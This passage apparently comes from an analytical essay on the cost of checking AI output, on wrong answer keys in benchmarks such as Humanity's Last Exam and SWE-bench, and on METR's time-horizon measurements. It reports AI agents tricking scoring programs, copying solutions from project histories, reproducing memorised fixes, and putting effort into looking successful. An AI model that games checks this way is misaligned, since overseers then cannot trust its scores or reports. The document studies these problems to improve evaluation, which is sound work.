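The verification formula bases cost on waiting time. The hospital needs a year of attendance records to judge its scheduler. If the expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 2, the year's 8,760 hours give a verification cost of $438,000. But most of that year is waiting, and counting the missed appointments at the end might take a day.

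Catalini and colleagues answer that the cost includes both the time spent checking and the "duration of liability", the period in which an error can go undetected and somebody remains responsible for it. A venture capital partner who approves an investment answers for it for years, even if reading the proposal took an afternoon. This liability is a real cost, but its size depends on how much there is to lose, and the formula has no term for that. It assigns the same verification cost to a poster campaign and a new type of bridge joint if both take a year to show whether they work.

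The formula also omits the effort of checking. The paper's example of checking that is possible but too expensive is auditing every line of a huge AI-written program. A reviewer could start that audit immediately, and the expense comes from the time spent reading. Nothing in the formula makes a million lines harder to check than a thousand, unless "latency" is stretched to include reading time.

Dividing by experience has its own problem, because it treats an expert's forecast as the result. An oncologist with twice the experience may be better at guessing which drug will work, but patients do not respond to the drug twice as fast. A hospital that relies on the oncologist's guess has an informed opinion but still does not know the outcome.

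These costs need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers reduces a backlog of reading but does not shorten a wait. Insurance can move liability to somebody else without anyone learning sooner whether the work was right. A manager who sees only a single number for the cost to verify cannot tell which problem the firm has.

### The budget for checking

In the core model, the verification budget is fixed and the same for every task. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let firms choose it. A firm then spends more on checking if it deploys more agents or is liable for more of the damage, and less if its agents are better aligned. If it is liable for none of the damage, its budget falls to the minimum.

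The extension partly answers an objection in *Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with AI help. The post argues that lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on their work under a licence, so deploying unchecked output would end their careers rather than being "privately rational" as the paper claims. But Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to hire expert checkers in health care, finance and defence, where failure is expensive, and to skip checking where harm is spread thinly and enforcement is weak. The objection is a fair criticism of the core model, which gives a surgeon's decision and an advertising slogan the same budget. When applied to the extension, it mostly narrows down where unchecked work is likely.

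Checking can also be partial, which a yes-or-no test of affordability leaves out. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how thoroughly to check an AI's output and redoes the task after finding an error. Suppose doing the task by hand costs $100, and an agent does it for $5 and is right 80% of the time. A full check costs $30 and catches every error, while a lighter one costs $15 and catches half. The full check brings the expected cost to 5 + 30 + 0.2 × 100 = $55, with no errors left. The lighter check brings it to 5 + 15 + 0.1 × 100 = $30, with errors in 10% of the work. If the worker had $20 to spend on checking, Catalini and colleagues' model would class this task as too expensive to check, even though the worker could afford to catch half the errors. They do expect firms to fall back on samples and spot checks as the volume of work grows, but their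 formulas don't include partial checks of a task.

Whether firms will spend too little on checking is also open. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will whenever they bear less than the full cost of the harm, because one firm's checking produces tools and knowledge that others use for free. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who pay for verification such as hidden tests, and finds that they do not necessarily buy too little of it when AI capacity is held fixed. If the firms share no common risk, a small joint cut in checking would leave society better off. A common risk adds a reason to check, because checking then also makes losses less likely.

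In the same model, moving a little money from AI capacity to checking is still worthwhile. The firms get about as much useful work from fewer agents, and the agents put less of their effort into looking successful. "Too little checking" is therefore relative to the number of agents in use, and the problem may be that there are too many agents.

### Whether human judgement remains

In a rival view, people supply judgement to improving tools. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model AI and computers as cognitive tools that replace skill in carrying out a task. They distinguish two kinds of judgement. "Opportunity judgement", the ability to see where a process could start or improve, always becomes more valuable as the tools get better. "Payoff judgement", the ability to know which action to take in a given situation, may or may not become more valuable.

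Catalini and colleagues present this as a theory in which human judgement is the essential complement to AI. That is too strong for payoff judgement, which is where Catalini and colleagues place the ability to recognise good output. Payoff judgement is the kind closest to verification, and Agrawal and colleagues do not claim that people will stay valuable for it.

One reply from Catalini and colleagues is that agents will acquire both kinds of judgement as they learn to simulate situations they have never encountered. On this view, the human advantage keeps shrinking as more work becomes measurable. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says that people who invoke scope, taste or judgement to protect their work from AI are mostly fooling themselves. But he exempts frontier research, fields that run on social consensus such as politics, and deciding what is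 worth doing, which leaves a good deal of room for judgement. How quickly agents will take over the rest is a forecast that the model assumes rather than derives.

Their other reply is better, because it holds even if human judgement always keeps its advantage. A manager who can judge one agent's work doesn't have enough hours to judge the work of a hundred agents at once, however able the manager is.

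The cost curves leave out the volume of output. The cost to verify a task does not depend on how many times agents perform it, so if one contract is affordable to check, contracts count as verifiable whether agents write ten a day or ten million. The paper says that the verified share must fall beyond some volume, but its formula for that share has no term for volume. In Gan's formula, a higher volume of output lowers the share checked, so it captures the argument about a hundred agents better than the cost curves do.

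### Criticism and evidence

Nobody has fitted the two cost curves to data. Task entropy and experience have no agreed unit, and the paper's chart of the four regimes is an illustration. Catalini and colleagues say that the core model takes wages, budgets and the growth of compute as given, and they leave the full mathematics of the extensions to a later version. Their claim that the gap is "structurally destined to widen" follows if computing power keeps growing and checking stays as dependent on human experience as they assume.

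Clark made a blunter criticism of the paper in *The AGI economy; testing AIs with generated games; and agent ecologies*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI. Clark found the paper fun and took its main argument seriously, but wondered whether it was "theory slop", because parts of it read like AI-generated text and the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument. Clark added that there is no real way to know. The authors do thank four AI models for help with the manuscript, and say that they themselves supplied "intent and verification".

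What the equations add matters more than who wrote them. The four regimes are useful because without them readers could easily miss that the exposure can be 0.3 when the gap is only 0.1. The theorem about unlimited compute adds little to its starting assumption.

As evidence, Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. This fits the model, but these were also things that early systems could produce. It is also slightly at odds with the model's rule that firms hand a task to agents as soon as that costs less than the wage, whether or not anyone can check the result. If early users avoided work they could not check, they were more careful than the rule implies. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to reduce that caution. They give examples of automated systems that failed, such as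 the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", but no measure of how much unchecked work firms now accept.

Gan's study comes closest to a test. Gan had a language model score 19,265 descriptions of work tasks from the American occupational database O\*NET by how far each task involves producing something rather than judging it. Four people scored a sample of 200 for comparison. On a scale of 100, two people's scores differed by 24 points on average, so even distinguishing doing from checking is hard. The language model's scores agreed with the average of the four better than a single person's scores agreed with the other three.

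White-collar occupations that consist largely of producing grew more slowly than those that involve more judging. Gan found this pattern in every period since 2012, with no detectable break after 2022. AI that made execution cheap would be expected to produce the same pattern, but something other than generative AI must explain at least the earlier years. Most of the difference in growth was between broad families of occupations, such as office work and management. Gan also says that the occupational data do not test whether output is outgrowing people's capacity to check it.

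Gan looked at one place that records both submissions and reviews, the machine-learning conference ICLR. The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, so by this simple count no gap has opened. But reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. If checking has become worse at ICLR, the decline is in how carefully each review is done, and neither the four regimes nor Gan's formula has a term for that.

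## How wrong answer keys limit what a benchmark can show

Careless checking does lasting damage in a benchmark, because somebody checks the answer key once and everyone else relies on it for years. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions, which developers use to compare their best models. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the key's answer is oganesson. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, criticised this answer in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Physicists have made only five atoms of oganesson, theorists expect it to be a solid, and papers on the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answers radon, the rarest noble gas found in nature, is marked wrong.

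### The highest score a model can get

Suppose a model's true accuracy is *a*, a share *e* of the keys are wrong, and a wrong answer matches a wrong key with probability *g*. On questions with correct keys, the model earns a point whenever it is right. On questions with wrong keys, it earns a point only if it makes the same mistake as the key. Its measured score is therefore:

(1 − e)a + e(1 − a)g

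For a perfect model, *a* is 1, so the second term is 0 and the score is 1 − e. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, contain errors. If each of those errors were a wrong key, a perfect model would score 93.5%. The best models already score above 90%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* article on HLE. Most of the apparent room for improvement on MMLU may therefore not exist.

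The table shows what happens when 5% of keys are wrong and a wrong answer never matches a wrong key (*e* = 0.05, *g* = 0). A marked failure is an answer that the benchmark scores as wrong.

| True accuracy | Measured score | Share of marked failures where the model was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

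Errors in the answer key hardly matter for a mediocre model, because nearly all of its marked failures are real mistakes. But if 5% of the key is wrong and a model is right 99% of the time, about five out of six of its marked failures are correct answers. Key errors start to cause most of the marked failures roughly when the model's own error rate falls below that of the key. A developer who reads through a very strong model's marked failures to find its weaknesses will therefore mostly find errors in the key.

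Wrong keys also shrink the measured differences between models. Each extra point of true accuracy adds only 1 − e(1 + g) points to the score, so in the table a lead of 5 points becomes 4.75. Near the top, the number of remaining errors is more informative, and wrong keys distort it more. A model that improves from 90% to 95% true accuracy halves its errors, but its marked failures fall by only about a third, from 14.5% to 9.75%.

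The formula assumes that every question has one right answer and that the grader compares answers correctly, so a right answer never matches a wrong key. It also assumes that the model is equally likely to answer correctly whether the key is right or wrong, which is doubtful if the people who wrote the keys made mistakes most often on the hardest questions.

Finally, it treats *g* as a matter of chance. If the answer is a number, a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong key by chance. If there are five options, a random wrong choice matches a wrong key one time in four. But a model and the person who wrote the key can also make the same mistake for the same reason. One HLE question asks how long a pharmacist may keep an opened ampoule in a sterile environment, and its key gives one hour. FutureHouse reads the official standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring the contents of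 an ampoule to be used immediately. It suspects that the question writer relied on a misleading slide, which also misleads AI research tools. On such a question, a model can earn a point by relying on the same bad source as the question writer.

### Why hard benchmarks collect errors

People who build a hard benchmark usually discard the questions that current models can already answer, which can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have wrong keys, and a model misses a tenth of the other 95. It will be marked wrong on about 9.5 questions with correct keys, and on all 5 with wrong keys unless it happens to repeat one of the mistakes. If the builders keep only the questions marked wrong, 5 of the remaining 14.5, or about 34%, have wrong keys.

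Filtering questions with a better model leaves a larger share with wrong keys. If the model misses only 2% of the 95 sound questions, about 72% of the questions that survive have wrong keys. A weak model that misses 90% of the sound questions would leave the error rate almost unchanged, at 5.5%. Each new generation of benchmarks has to be hard for stronger models, so benchmark developers need to check the keys more carefully each time.

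For HLE, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised, contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of these passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. This is only an illustration, since some attempts were probably reworked versions of the same question.

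Human review could have removed most of the errors, but the reviewers mainly checked whether a question was precise, difficult and suitable. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) excused them from fully verifying the author's reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. The organisers also offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, but a question that the models answered correctly could not win. FutureHouse blames this incentive for "gotcha" questions that confused their own authors. Wrong answers could get into the key without anyone cheating, because an honest author who saw every model fail had no particular reason to suspect the key.

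### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to check the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers and supported about half. The remaining fifth depended on how one read the question or the evidence.

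HLE's organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. Several experts reviewed each question, and its author could reply. Sometimes one reviewer confirmed the answer with a decades-old paper that the others had missed. When the organisers counted every question with at least one dissenting expert, the rate on the same questions rose to 25%, so a large part of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's comes from how much disagreement is needed to count an answer as wrong.

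The organisers also say that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work and are hard to confirm in the literature. This is a fair defence of the answers, which may well be right, but a weaker defence of the benchmark. An answer that only its author can confirm isn't human-verified ground truth in the useful sense, because if a model gives a different answer, nobody else can tell which is wrong.

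The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for HLE as a whole. They hired students from leading American universities to solve 200 sampled questions in full, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and repeated the exercise on a new sample of 200. With a sample that size, chance alone could move the estimate by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the author's reasoning. Several models attempted each question eight times, and reviewers on the team made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

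Some of the 1,143 corrections changed only the author's reasoning, which isn't scored, so they don't imply an error rate of 46%. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many corrections affected scoring. On the questions without images, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the questions where the team had changed the question or the answer. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

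The same scores show where the simple formula fails. On the changed questions, the corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 19.0% to 48.9% and GPT-5.2's from 14.4% to 52.5%. This reversed their order, which could not happen if both models had been equally likely to match a wrong key. Over the whole set, Gemini stayed ahead, but its lead fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The corrections may also favour some models, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding what to correct.

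In the newest and harshest audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, mostly from Yale, review HLE's physics questions in their own subfields. The model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt at 98 of the 202 questions without images. The physicists attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its answer key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Removing those 86 questions raised the model's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

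This fits the prediction that most of a very strong model's marked failures come from errors in the benchmark, but the rise in the score is little evidence by itself. Dropping 86 questions that a model always fails would raise its score from 47.3% to about 82% even if nothing was wrong with the questions. The result therefore depends on the physicists' judgement of each question, and they could see the model's answer while judging. They also reviewed only failures, so they would have missed any question where the model's answer matched a wrong key.

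The same team's work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, avoids most of this difficulty. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after the physicists removed only one problem and repaired 29 by correcting reference answers or adding missing assumptions. A problem repaired in another benchmark lacked such an assumption. It asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

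Sometimes the key was right but the grader marked a correct answer wrong. PHYBench, another physics benchmark, asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth on top. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the program that compared the formulas gave the model no credit. Across six physics benchmarks, the team attributed 194 apparent failures to faulty questions or keys, 95 to graders and 19 to the model. The model's real mistakes include one on an HLE question, where it correctly found the three numbers it needed but added up their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves, as the question had asked.

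The estimates for HLE look contradictory side by side, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer after review | About 18% |
| HLE's organisers | Samples of 200 from all subjects | Experts disagree with the answer after review | 15.4% |
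| Zhai and colleagues | All without images | The question or answer needed correction | About 26%, with others uncertain |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 in physics | The question or key is defective, among those the model always failed | At least 43% |

Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at once, more than a third of those in mathematics and biology had plainly wrong answers. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not determine whether about two-thirds or more of the answers were right. An audit of the physics questions will therefore find few faults if it counts only proven errors, but many if it requires every question to be well defined. Developers can conclude that HLE's ceiling is probably between 70% and 85% overall and lower in some subjects, and that a gap of a few points between two models near that ceiling means very little.

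### Tests that correct programs can't pass

The tests in programming benchmarks can be wrong in the same ways as written answers. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a problem that somebody reported in an open-source project and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests that include those written for the programmer's fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

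By early 2026, the best score on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

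One task shows how a correct solution can fail. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of how a piece of software is organised. A user reported that the program ignored type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`. The tests import a function with that name, but the task description doesn't mention it. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

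In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the programmer had fixed three reported problems at once. The description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they were told about and failed because they hadn't fixed the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, where flawed tests were bound to be common. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and nobody re-examined the other 362. If no solution could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, just above the best score at the time. The audit also could not show how many tests were too easy, because o3 would rarely have failed a task with weak tests. Weak tests are a concern here because the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

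### When a model has seen the answers

Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One, from the web framework Django, required a new setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1, which the model had evidently learned from Django's published release notes.

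A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model saw its questions or answers in training. To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recalled one fix, including the line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5 had been given the correct fix and could have revealed it, so a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for this.

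In the formula, contamination raises *g* as well as accuracy, because a model that has memorized the key will match it even where the key is wrong. Matching wrong answers can therefore be a sign of contamination. A model with only subject knowledge could not score above 1 − e unless it made the same mistakes as the author. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that one reward model agreed with 78% of the labels the paper's method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The benchmark may have been in the model's training data, or the developers may have tuned the model too closely to it.

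Correcting the labels can also show that a model has not simply memorised them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model has to decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses. After reviewers changed 211 of the published labels, GPT-5.5 gained a point on 190 of these and lost one on 5. A model that had memorised the published labels would have kept giving them and lost points, so GPT-5.5 was plainly not repeating the old key. The size of the gain is weaker evidence of GPT-5.5's ability, because models had helped to choose which labels people should review.

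Benchmark organisers usually guard against overfitting by keeping questions private. HLE's organisers hold back a separate set so they can check whether a model does better on the public questions than on the private ones. This doesn't fix wrong answer keys, and it makes them harder to find, because outsiders like FutureHouse can't audit private questions.

### How models scored 80% on a benchmark that was 30% broken

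When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and fewer signs of contamination. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher with the final say judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

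If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%. Some of the broken tasks must therefore have been passable, partly because their tests were weak. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault the engineers named most often was tests that check too little, which an incomplete solution can pass. But a model that passed all of these tasks and every sound one would still have scored only 75.3% by the engineers' count. At least another 5 points must have come from tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or incomplete instructions.

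A model can pass some of these too, by guessing the expected name for a function from the style of the surrounding code, remembering it from training, or looking the answer up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A score of 80.3% therefore combines sound work, incomplete work, good guesses and copying, in proportions that can't be determined from the score alone.

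A blogger had warned about the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended it. With help from Anthropic's model Claude, the blogger audited 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that the most common fault was tests that checked too little. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supplied an email address, so they did not show whether the new feature worked.

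In another task, the tests required a wrong answer. The software had a rule for checking that a value is not in a list, but it mistakenly did the opposite. The programmers later corrected this, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return "true", but the test expects "false". Only a program with the same mistake can pass, so this is the kind of wrong key in the formula.

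The blogger's sample was small but random, which gives it an advantage over much larger audits that start from failures. Those audits can reveal tests that are too strict, but tests that are too weak show up among the tasks that models pass, where developers have less reason to look.

### Using models to find the errors

Stronger models make wrong answer keys matter more, but also easier to find. OpenAI argues that agents can now inspect instructions, tests and attempted solutions across a whole benchmark in a depth that used to be impractical. Its audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers some support. When the agent-based review assigned a task to a category of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it 74% of the time. The engineers judged more tasks faulty than the agents did, so the agents seem to have been cautious about calling a task faulty.

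The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the engineers could read the automated analysis before they chose their final labels. They formed their own view first, but the analysis may still have moved their labels closer to the agents'. Both also examined only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither could find any broken task that the filter missed among the other 445.

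AI auditors agree less when there is no program to run. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had models from three companies audit a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. Any two of the models agreed on 60 to 68% of the answer pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. They differed mainly in how sure they had to be before calling a label wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, at least two of the models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. A developer who relied on one auditor could therefore count five times as many errors as a developer who required all three to agree.

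Another approach finds suspect questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers, without asking a model to judge them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses this pattern to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is. If able test-takers miss a question that weaker ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 81% of the questions flagged by one such statistical indicator had a wrong label or no clear right answer, compared with 3% of the questions it did not flag. Some of the errors came from older datasets that the benchmark's makers had copied without checking.

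The method needs some models to get the answer right and others to get it wrong. If every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, nothing looks unusual. Audits that start from models' failures miss these errors too. *Jais 3* describes an audit in which three leading models reviewed suspicious questions in 15 Arabic benchmark sets. The key was the most common source of problems, especially in translated questions, where the translation can change which answer is correct. The paper acknowledges that the procedure can't detect a defective question that all the selected models had answered "correctly".

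To estimate how many errors of this kind remain, people have to check a random sample of questions, including ones that the models passed. This is expensive, and a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. An auditor who checks 200 random questions and finds 10 wrong keys would estimate an error rate of 5%, plus or minus about 3 points. A model that answered every question correctly could then score anywhere from 92% to 98%, so a model that scores 92% may be making no real mistakes or may be getting one question in sixteen wrong.

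## Measuring tasks that take experts days or weeks

When models near the top of a benchmark, its makers can repair the answer key or set harder tasks. In software, the obvious way to make a task harder is to make it longer, and METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of these horizons shows them growing exponentially since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

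### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of tasks that a program can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people typically attempt each task. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times only, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

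The model then attempts every task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts in which the model may have tricked the scoring program, and several people check those attempts and correct the scores. All this takes at least one to two weeks per model.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

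Here *t* is the task length in minutes, *p* is the chance of success, and *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A larger β means success falls off faster as tasks get longer, and for a given β, a larger α means a more capable model. When *p* is 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(*t*) equals α ÷ β. This *t* is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose β is about 0.69, which means that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with a four-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. On a 16-hour task, its odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

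### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance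 of success.

Two hours is how long the task would take a newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who already knows the project would need less time, so METR's task lengths probably overstate how long the same work takes in an ordinary job. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors.

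The horizon applies to self-contained tasks with clear success criteria in a few technical fields, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. It has seen similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The measure hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried it on video understanding, the time people needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

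### How the suite ran out

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only 5 of these 31 tasks and estimated the lengths of the other 26. In the earlier suite, it had timed people on 6 of the 14.

The extra tasks made the estimates more precise for a few weeks. The table shows the 50% horizons of five models on the enlarged suite, in order of release.

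| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | Confidence interval (hours) | Upper end ÷ estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 | 5.3–66 | 5.5 |

On the old suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and enlarging the suite nearly halved that ratio. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its interval was wider than Opus 4.5's on the enlarged suite. METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes to locate the 50% point, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's David Rein stressed in a post quoted by Understanding AI that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

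In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally either, but still concludes from it that a forecast made in January was much too conservative. Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and the estimate was already at 12 by early March. The conclusion is reasonable because even the bottom of the estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, is as high as the central estimate for the previous model.

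The results on a few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the chart, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the models it discussed. If a model passes 7 of 14 tasks of about the same length, its odds of success are even, so that length is its horizon. If it passes 9, its odds are 9 to 5, and its horizon on the round-number curve above is 1.8 times as long. Results on the rest of the suite would make this increase smaller.

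The critique also points out that many of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train on heavily and can buy from suppliers. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon without improving it at much else. The critique does not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, but a company that trains on such tasks for other reasons gets the same result.

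The growth rate also depends on which tasks are in the suite. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite (about 4.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days on the new one (about 6.9-fold). METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. On the new suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

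A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. These tasks therefore can't reliably distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a true horizon of 100.

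METR then had to judge new models in other ways. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that it was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on one task, a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview. The conclusion may well be right, but one task is weak evidence of how far the improvement extends, and part of the evidence came from the model's developer.

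### Why longer tasks cost so much

METR can establish that a task takes two weeks only by having someone spend two weeks on it. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Only successful attempts count, so the total would double if half the attempts failed.

Long tasks are also hard to write, because METR can't make one by stringing short tasks together. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The task writer has to understand that whole sequence and then write a program that accepts every good outcome and rejects the bad ones.

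Even shorter tasks often have faults. For the January update, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing or the scoring program had errors or was easy for agents to trick. These are the same kinds of fault as the wrong answer keys in other benchmarks, and each one wastes more time on a long task.

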